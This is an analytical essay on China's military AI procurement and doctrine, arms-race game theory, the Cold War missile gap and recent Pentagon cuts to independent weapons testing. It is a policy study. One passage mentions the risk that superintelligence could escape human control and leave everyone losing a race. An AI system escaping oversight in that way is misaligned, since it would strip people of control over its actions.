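Chinese military experts tend to describe the United States as a rival whose progress in AI is a reason to hurry, which is also how American officials describe China. China's leaders want AI in almost every part of the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA has published thousands of small contracts for AI, but these give little idea of what AI its units could use in a war.

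### Intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare is the Chinese military's term for war in which AI shapes command, weapons and decisions. It belongs to a theory of modernisation with three overlapping stages. Armed forces first mechanise by acquiring machinery, then "informatize" by connecting units through networks, and finally "intelligentize" by using AI to act on the data. *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon" but acknowledged that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had not yet finished mechanising.

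The goal of intelligentization entered defence policy gradually. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*, the 2015 white paper described intelligent weapons as a worldwide trend. In October 2017, three months after the government published its plan for AI leadership by 2030, Xi Jinping told a Communist Party congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. Under the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, the forces were then to pursue all three stages together.

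*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that the PLA had still issued no official guidance on how it would fight an AI-enabled war. Outsiders have therefore relied on articles by Chinese officers and academics, as *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) does. These articles are easy to overinterpret. The Washington Times (2026) described an "internal" report that called the future of air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized", but the Chinese military's own newspaper had printed it months earlier. A US Air Force think tank judged that the report reflected orthodox thinking, but that does not show that the PLA had adopted it as a plan.

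The PLA's requests to suppliers are more specific. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting:

| Area | What the PLA wants from AI | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Faster decisions and earlier warning of events | Software that predicts the direction of events from news and other sources |
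| Reconnaissance | Combining data from many sensors to find and follow targets | Recognising submarines by sound |
| Drones | Coordinating many machines at once | Controlling more than 80 aircraft over distances above 200 miles |
| Influence operations | Finding an audience's weaknesses and producing material to exploit them | A library of material in at least ten languages for making deepfakes |

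PLA doctrine explains the emphasis on data. Its planners hope to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that enemy forces need to fight together, and they want AI to find the weak points. To track an American warship, for example, software could first learn normal shipping patterns from the signals that civilian vessels broadcast. It would then flag a ship that did not fit, compare satellite and radar data to identify it, and keep updating its position until a missile reached it. The PLA has requested tools for most of these steps.

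Connecting the steps is probably harder than automating any one of them. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. They found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to recognise how difficult it is to integrate AI, which could also create new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

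Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI advice partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. This is a risky reason to adopt it, because a poorly trained officer is less likely to notice bad advice. The PLA's newspaper has long insisted that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can hold to this position. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study from the National Bureau of Asian Research, describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a "distant" prospect.

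### How a civilian supplier reaches the military

Military-civil fusion grew out of Deng Xiaoping's policy, from 1978, of encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi has used it to open defence work to more civilian suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) notes that officials now use the term less often in public, though their aims seem not to have changed.

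In the simplest case, a PLA unit advertises for a piece of software, and a company or university bids for the work. The project is often small and lasts three to six months. A supplier that does well may get access to more profitable contracts that the PLA does not advertise. Registered military suppliers can also receive subsidies.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, received investment from two regional governments and sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete military system. But the company was not new to defence, since its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute.

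Chinese universities also supply the military. Tsinghua University, one of China's best, won seven AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. ASPI, which assesses Chinese universities' defence ties, had rated East China Normal University low risk.

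The PLA can also use a civilian company's work without a contract. For example, a military unit can run an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba on its own computers. A PLA document that mentions DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that the military is interested in the model, but not that the company is helping the military.

### What the contracts show

In the best public study of what the PLA buys, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked some of the model's work by hand. Their definition of AI was broad enough to include logistics systems, virtual reality and smart manufacturing.

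The notices named 1,560 winners. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts:

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9m | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8m | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4m | $161,438 |

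The estimate of 410 is based on the average value of the state-owned companies' contracts and the share of their notices that gave no value. Companies reporting no state ownership won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed contract value. Most of the largest suppliers were long-established. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and the state-owned electronics group CETC won 90, while the most successful company reporting no state ownership, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek Digital, won 20.

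Military-civil fusion has therefore brought in many new suppliers without displacing the established ones. McFaul and colleagues do not credit the policy itself, since China's technology industry was growing quickly anyway. They also relied on companies' own statements about ownership, and some companies probably have state ties they do not report.

All three groups won between 61 and 63 per cent of the contracts they bid for. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state-owned companies face real competition, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. They included only suppliers that had won at least twice, which raises every group's success rate, and the notices listed no more than three bidders.

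The disclosed contracts were worth $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. The total is less than a tenth of one per cent of China's military spending, and somewhat more than the £300 million that Britain plans to spend on four AI programmes. It understates China's spending on military AI, because more than a quarter of the notices gave no value and the study excludes all classified contracts, so it does not show that China and Britain spend similar amounts. The researchers also concentrated on suppliers, so their results give little information about which branches of the PLA buy the most.

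The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 per cent (McFaul and colleagues report 16). Their total value rose by 12.5 per cent, so the growth came from more contracts rather than larger ones. An earlier CSET study examined 343 AI contracts from 2020, but it used different records, so the much larger number in the new study does not prove that purchases grew eightfold.

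Probasco and colleagues' study of requests has similar limits. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and many of the projects were probably experiments. The requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to them, so outsiders cannot easily check the findings.

### Evidence from 2026

More recent evidence suggests that the PLA is experimenting widely with AI, but much of it comes from sources with a stake in how it is received. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news summary by ChinaTechNews, the committees found that the PLA had used DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models in training for cyber operations and had explored using Chinese models for programming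 and medical records.

The committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI company Zhipu, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The visits could have been about buying software, testing a model or something more routine. The committees' chairmen want tighter limits on Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress the most worrying explanation.

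In August 2026 the PLA released a publicity video, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), of soldiers exercising with robot dogs and drones. The video proves that the machines exist, but not that they would work under jamming or that ordinary units have them.

Reports on training are more useful because they include problems. The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) described brigades trying out their own defences against drones and cited analysts who warned that duplicated effort could slow progress. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) found that the PLA was developing unmanned systems in response to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, but that institutional inertia might slow its learning. It acknowledged that the PLA's approach might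 still prove better in the long run.

### How Chinese experts judge the balance

Most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study thought that the United States was ahead in military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Several authors cited public reports of American tests as evidence of the American lead. A group at Tsinghua wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, which Bresnick considers an exaggeration.

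Chinese officials had made a similar judgement about their forces as a whole. In the 2019 white paper, they wrote that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and faced a growing technological gap. They accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority". But Liu Guozhi, a PLA general, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, since a country behind in older weapons may have a better chance with new ones.

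American policy and military operations add to China's sense of urgency. One industry leader in Bresnick's study feared that the technology dispute with the United States would make it "impossible" for Chinese firms to obtain the best foreign sensor technology, and wanted the government to fund domestic production. Most of the articles in the study were published before the American chip controls of October 2022, but a few already called for Chinese-made chips. In April 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that the PLA's newspaper had urged faster adoption of AI after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which it called a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare (Liu, 2026).

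These judgements are not neutral, because a researcher who wants funding has a reason to say that China is behind, while censorship discourages criticism of the PLA. The articles also predate China's recent progress in language models. American officials study Chinese procurement and Chinese authors study American tests, so each side probably sees more of the other's ambitions than of its failures, and both could sincerely believe that they need to catch up.

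There is little public evidence that Chinese military planners use national AI rankings. The government's 2017 AI plan cited China's position in research papers and patents, and a state institute publishes its own index, but neither the plan nor the index is a military document. The writers Bresnick studied cited American tests, and the PLA's newspaper cited a war. Internal planning papers are secret and may well use rankings.

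### The obstacles Chinese authors name

A lack of good training data is one of the main worries. Authors from a naval academy complained that the PLA still kept some records on paper, which makes them hard to share or use for training AI. Because the PLA has not fought a recent war, it takes some of its data from exercises that lack the scale and intensity of real combat. A model trained on this data could fail against an enemy who behaves differently. Some authors suggested simulations, training methods that need fewer examples, and help from commercial data companies. But simulations are expensive and can reproduce mistaken assumptions about the enemy.

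Many authors also worried that commanders could not tell why an AI system had recommended an attack, that an enemy could corrupt its training data, and that it might fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Others pointed to weak testing standards, poor sensors and communications links too slow for large amounts of video. The US military has some of the same problems. Bresnick could not establish whether anyone in command shared these concerns, so they do not prove that the PLA will be cautious.

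### China's statements and its conduct

Chinese officials present their country as a peaceful power reacting to others. In the 2019 white paper, they called their defence policy "defensive in nature" and warned of growing signs of arms races. China has also warned the United States against letting AI "determine life and death" on the battlefield, according to a South China Morning Post headline. Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the PLA Air Force told representatives of more than 30 countries that it wanted the "peaceful development" of unmanned technology. The event showcased unmanned products and took place just before an air show where the Air Force planned to display more.

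China, like the United States, has bought drones while calling for rules on them, which is not necessarily hypocritical. Some of the PLA's requests are harder to reconcile with China's statements, however. China says it opposes an arms race in space, but the PLA has sought algorithms to identify satellites and track their orbits. These could help it avoid collisions as well as aim weapons, though China has already shown that it can destroy a satellite. The requests for deepfake systems are harder to explain as defence, although the PLA has also asked for tools to detect deepfakes.

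Some of the concern about an arms race is probably genuine. Most of the experts Bresnick cites thought that AI and other new technologies could encourage arms racing and pre-emptive strikes, and make wars harder to contain. They wrote this for other Chinese specialists, not a foreign audience. They still appeared to favour developing the weapons, because they thought these gave the PLA its best chance of winning.

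## How belief in a race changes the choice between speed and safety

A state that thinks a rival is close behind can have a rational reason to use a technology before it is safe. American officials and Chinese military writers both treat the other country's progress as a reason to hurry, so the argument applies to both countries. In theory, the risk a state takes depends on how close it thinks the rival is, how much it would suffer by losing, and how much it expects the result to depend on speed. A national AI ranking is at most evidence of how close the rival is.

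### When one state's defence worries another

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains how states that want peace can still end up in an arms race. Jervis compares them to hunters trying to trap a stag. If everyone helps, they all eat well, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will run off after a rabbit has a reason to chase one first. Similarly, two governments could both prefer to test military AI carefully but cut the tests short because each expects the other to.

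In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep saying there is one.

Jervis thinks the strongest pressure comes from the harm of being exploited, which happens when a state holds back and its rival does not. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Likewise, planners can accept a rival getting military AI first if they expect it mainly to improve logistics, but not if they expect it to decide a war.

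Leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the real danger. They may also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered the cases where only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and it favoured building. It left out the case where neither built. Thinking of AI competition as a race can have the same effect, because people who imagine a contest with one winner may not consider that both sides could slow down.

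The security dilemma also depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis combines the two conditions:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offence from defence** | Most dangerous: arms races are likely, and each side has a reason to strike first | A milder dilemma: both sides may be able to feel secure |
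| **Outsiders can tell offence from defence** | Aggression is possible, but preparations give a warning | Safest |

### Software that outsiders cannot inspect

Fortifications are Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon, because they cannot move into enemy territory. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns are more useful to an attacker. Many weapons fall in between, but a rival can still learn something from their range, mobility and number. Offensive forces usually take time to build, so other states have some warning.

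AI software offers few of these clues. A model that finds flaws in computer networks can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's. Software that tracks ships can guide a coastguard patrol or a missile. An update could turn a defensive program into an offensive one overnight, without any factory or troop movement for a satellite to photograph. Outsiders also can't see how thoroughly an army tests its software, so a government that tests carefully can't easily prove it and reassure its rival.

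The machines that run the software still partly separate offensive from defensive AI. A gun that shoots down drones over an airbase cannot attack another country, whatever software aims it, whereas a long-range drone can. AI for hacking or planning battles is much harder to classify, and belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offence and defence cannot be told apart.

Analysts disagree about whether AI would favour a surprise attack. Rendall and colleagues report that some fear it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to work even against superintelligence. But even an unjustified fear of a surprise attack could make a government quick to act in a crisis.

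### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and safety as a mathematical game. The players are teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI, but the game can also describe other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the higher score wins and uses its AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

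A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower then reasons as follows:

- To overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s*, it must choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*.
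- Overtaking is therefore worth almost *s* − *d* to it.
- Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- Overtaking pays if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can remove the follower's reason to overtake by limiting its own safety to *d*/*e*, or to 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
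|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the top row, the leader would like to be safer. But if it raised its safety level to 0.8, the follower could win with a level just below 0.3, and would prefer that to a rival's victory, which it values at zero.

The game gives some support to people who want the United States to stay far ahead of China, because a leader in the game with a big enough lead takes no risk. Rendall and colleagues discuss a version of this argument by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought the United States could give up part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. They object that the American government may not choose to use its lead that way. The game also starts with the lead already in place, so it leaves out any safety measures a country skips to get it.

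### Why better information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Each capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | High enmity, skill matters more (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
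|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes large risks if its rival is almost as strong. But with less enmity and less reward for skill, as in the right-hand column, public information can be safer than private information.

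The team with the higher score always wins this game, which is unrealistic because research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If one state's score is ahead by *g*, its probability of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *g*))

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how strongly a lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, cutting corners on safety barely improves a state's chances, so both sides stay fairly safe.

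In the main simulation, which assumes very hostile states, public information was more dangerous than private information only when small leads were decisive enough (*m* above about 6). Below that, public information was safer, mainly because weak states no longer gambled that their rival was weak too. Publishing accurate comparisons of military AI could therefore reduce the danger while progress is unpredictable and increase it once small leads become decisive.

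Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the risk. Saying that the winner of the AI race will rule the world encourages listeners to believe in both high enmity and high decisiveness. Either belief can lead a government to cut corners even if its estimate of the gap stays the same.

The atomic bomb has been cited as an example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government then greatly increased its spending. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which explains the change at least as well.

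### What a wrong ranking would do

Armstrong and colleagues assume that whatever the teams know is true. The same game can show what happens when a leader relies on a mistaken ranking. In this example, enmity is 0.5, the true lead is 0.2 and the follower knows the truth:

| What the leader believes | Safety it chooses | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leads by 0.2 (correct) | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
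| It leads by 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| It is 0.2 behind | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| It leads by 0.5 | 1 | Follower | Just over 20% |

A leader that wrongly thinks it is behind expects its rival to choose a safety level of 0.4 and cuts its own to 0.2 to keep up. It would have won anyway, so it gains nothing from the extra risk. A complacent leader loses the race, but the follower can win with a safety level of almost 0.8, so a disaster becomes much less likely.

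Alarm is the worse mistake here, judged by the leader's own values. It cuts the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.2, whereas complacency leaves it at almost 0.4. With enmity of 1, complacency would reduce the payoff to zero, because the leader would place no value on the follower's success. A defence ministry that places no value on its rival's success will worry much more about underestimating the rival than about overestimating it.

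Real rankings could cause either mistake, because ASPI's paper counts put China ahead and Stanford's index puts the United States ahead. Neither ranking measures *d*, the lead in the technology the two sides are racing to use.

### One winner, one prize and a fixed price for safety

Most competition over military AI does not have a single winner. An army that installs targeting software a year after its rival still has the software, and spies may steal what the rival knows. A single winner is more plausible with superintelligence, if the first country to build it could stop others from following. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country could win such a race, and that everyone could lose if the AI escaped human control.

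A race may be no safer when both sides end up using the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take less care.

Countries may also want different prizes. China, for example, could value wide use of AI in its factories more than having the best model. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain is impossible in a game with only one prize.

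The game assumes that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit, which is probably its weakest assumption for military AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that wartime pressure to deploy unsafe AI depends on how much safety slows progress and how much armed forces prefer reliable, predictable systems. An army gains little by rushing out software that mistakes its own tanks for the enemy's. Early tests can also save time by revealing faults that would take longer to fix later.

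Some precautions slow an army down. Having a person check every target takes longer than letting software fire by itself, and longer trials delay a weapon's deployment. An army has the least reason to accept such delays when the people at risk are foreign civilians rather than its own soldiers.

A wide gap can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a technology before they know how to limit its dangers. In the model, a moderately hostile follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A very hostile state that is far behind may take the risk, which weakens the argument that staying far ahead is safer.

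### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" is the best-known case of a mistaken estimate that supported an arms build-up. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts had little other evidence. They knew of only four to six long-range test flights since that August, according to a *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department.

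The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history that the CIA published, report these forecasts:

| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected |
|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 500 by 1960 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 100 by 1960 |
| Air Force, 1960 | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 100 by mid-1961 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 by mid-1961 |

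The Soviet Union had deployed two intercontinental ballistic missiles by the end of 1960. In 1961 it had four, while the United States had about 40, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022).

Soviet secrecy and boasting contributed to the error. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. Some Americans also benefited from high estimates. The Air Force, which made the highest estimates, could use them to argue for a larger budget, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his 1960 presidential campaign.

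Analysts also estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build rather than how many it probably would. The Pentagon began presenting probable numbers to Congress only in January 1960. The CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) acknowledged that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. It partly blamed public comparisons of estimated Soviet capabilities with planned American programmes. The agency was defending its record, but these comparisons were misleading because they measured a guess about one country against a plan for the other.

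After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for long-range attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that belief in a Soviet lead pushed the country into a risky build-up, which reached more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. But most of those missiles entered service after American leaders learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead, so the mistaken belief cannot explain the whole build-up. Programmes already under way may have been hard to stop, and the Soviet Union remained a dangerous rival.

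The missile gap shows that a false estimate can help to justify building weapons faster. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the histories record missile numbers rather than whether tests were skipped. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, hurrying created a different danger by bringing forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

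### Where the comparison with AI fails

Missiles could be counted, but to correct the American estimates, satellite photographs had to show that the Soviet Union was not hiding large numbers of them. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had also told American intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Even an accurate estimate of AI can go out of date within months.

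AI may also make bluffing easier. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a country could fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on trying to copy something that may be impossible.

In some ways, today's analysts know far more than Cold War analysts did. They can test many of China's best models themselves, whereas their predecessors couldn't test Soviet missiles. But the missile gap arose because analysts had too little information about weapons, and national AI rankings, though they contain plenty of data, don't measure weapons.

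Even a full count of AI weapons would be less conclusive than the count of 40 missiles against four, because it would not show which side had tested its software properly.

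## Whether race language has made states deploy faster

American leaders often describe AI as a race, and since 2025 the Pentagon has weakened some of its checks on new weapons. It is much harder to show that race language led to this change. Officials usually gave other reasons for their decisions, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran were also reasons for armed forces to hurry.

### The case against race language

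In 2018 Cambridge University researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that calling AI development a race could discourage careful testing and cooperation even if no race existed. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this warning to superintelligence, arguing that there was little evidence that China was rushing to build it. American talk of a race has continued. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which rules out an outcome that both countries could accept.

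Abiri (2025), a law professor, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and politicians use the idea of a race to block regulation, and sets aside whether the race is real. They propose what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules in exchange for speed. Abiri rejects the three assumptions this exchange depends on: that the resulting lead will last, that the rules slow developers down, and that a country without safeguards is safer for being ahead.

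Abiri's strongest argument is about the American lead over China. Abiri cites a fall in the gap between the two countries' models from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Percentage gaps are a poor measure, but better estimates, which put China only months behind, support the same conclusion. The evidence that rules impose little burden is weaker, because much of it comes from studies of environmental regulation. Studies of pollution limits for car makers are a poor guide to how long an army needs to test a drone swarm. The dangers Abiri describes, such as disinformation and help with biological weapons, also come mostly from civilian products.

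In civilian policy, politicians have openly cited competition with China to argue against regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered banning American states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.

### The case that the rivalry is real

The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that countries were spending too small a share of their military budgets on AI for the competition to count as an arms race. But he warned that armed forces might cut testing short for fear that their rivals were doing so. His spending argument is weaker now, since AI and autonomy make up about 7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget request for 2027, although Congress may refuse most of the money. His warning about testing doesn't depend on total spending, because an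 army can rush a single cheap drone into service.

People who defend race language reply that it describes a real rivalry. China's armed forces are buying AI, and the Pentagon believes that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Deterrence works only if Chinese leaders think they would lose. Long trials could make an attack more likely if they left American forces without enough drones, and a war over Taiwan would probably kill far more people than faulty software. Critics of hasty deployment should therefore also count the harm from delay.

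This is a good reason to hurry some weapons, but only if they work, which an army finds out by testing them. The rival must also believe that the weapons do what is claimed. The Lowy Institute describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the American ships blockading Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis were programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. The threat might have deterred the Soviet Union, but only if its leaders believed that the ships were really autonomous, and they could easily have suspected a bluff.

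Both camps can accept that the rivalry exists, but they disagree about whether talking of a race leads officials to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The Pentagon's recent decisions offer some evidence.

### Cuts to independent testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major weapons. Congress requires this office so that someone independent of a weapon's developers checks whether the weapon works. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times (2025).

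The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the civilian posts before and after the order. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office later regained some of them:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
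| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The cyber team had almost recovered by January 2026, while the land warfare team had about a quarter of its former posts. The office oversaw 237 programmes in the 2021 fiscal year, 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the recent drop to several factors, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it.

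The reorganisation made some of the office's work more efficient. But GAO also found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The armed services run most of the trials themselves, so the cuts do not prove that any weapon was tested less, though they make it less likely that an outsider would notice if one were.

New military AI could be especially easy to miss. Developers of AI-guided drones, for example, have reason to choose the "middle tier" route, which is faster and meant to produce working equipment within about five years. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes.

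Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon's independent test office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly, and that cutting its staff supported the department's "America First" strategy. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he also expected to save $300 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that former senior officials agreed the cuts could get weapons to the forces sooner, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

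None of these reasons mentions China or AI. A wish to deploy weapons rapidly is consistent with fear of a rival, but defence secretaries have complained about slow purchasing for decades. The cuts also reduced oversight of ships, aircraft and land vehicles. An official worried mainly about an AI race would have had little reason to cut that oversight, unless they saw the race as a reason to remove anything slow.

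### Waivers of other rules

The link between race language and weaker checks is more direct in the January 2026 AI strategy, because the memorandum that mentions an "AI arms race" also created the board that can waive Pentagon rules.

An order to remove obstacles is still only evidence of intent. Little is public about which rules the board has waived. It may have waived something like a duplicate security form, which would save the Pentagon time at almost no risk, or something like a trial of targeting software in bad weather, which would be close to what the critics fear.

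The strategy also followed more than a year of rapid improvement in commercial AI products and nearly four years of war in Ukraine. The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, attracted more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Many staff could already use such a tool at home, so they had little need to believe in a race with China to want it at work. For office work, good commercial products probably explain the speed of adoption better than international rivalry does.

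### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who may limit the military's use of AI. In early 2026 Anthropic was the only one of GenAI.mil's original suppliers whose models also worked in the Pentagon's classified systems, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to CBS News, the Pentagon replied that these uses were already forbidden.

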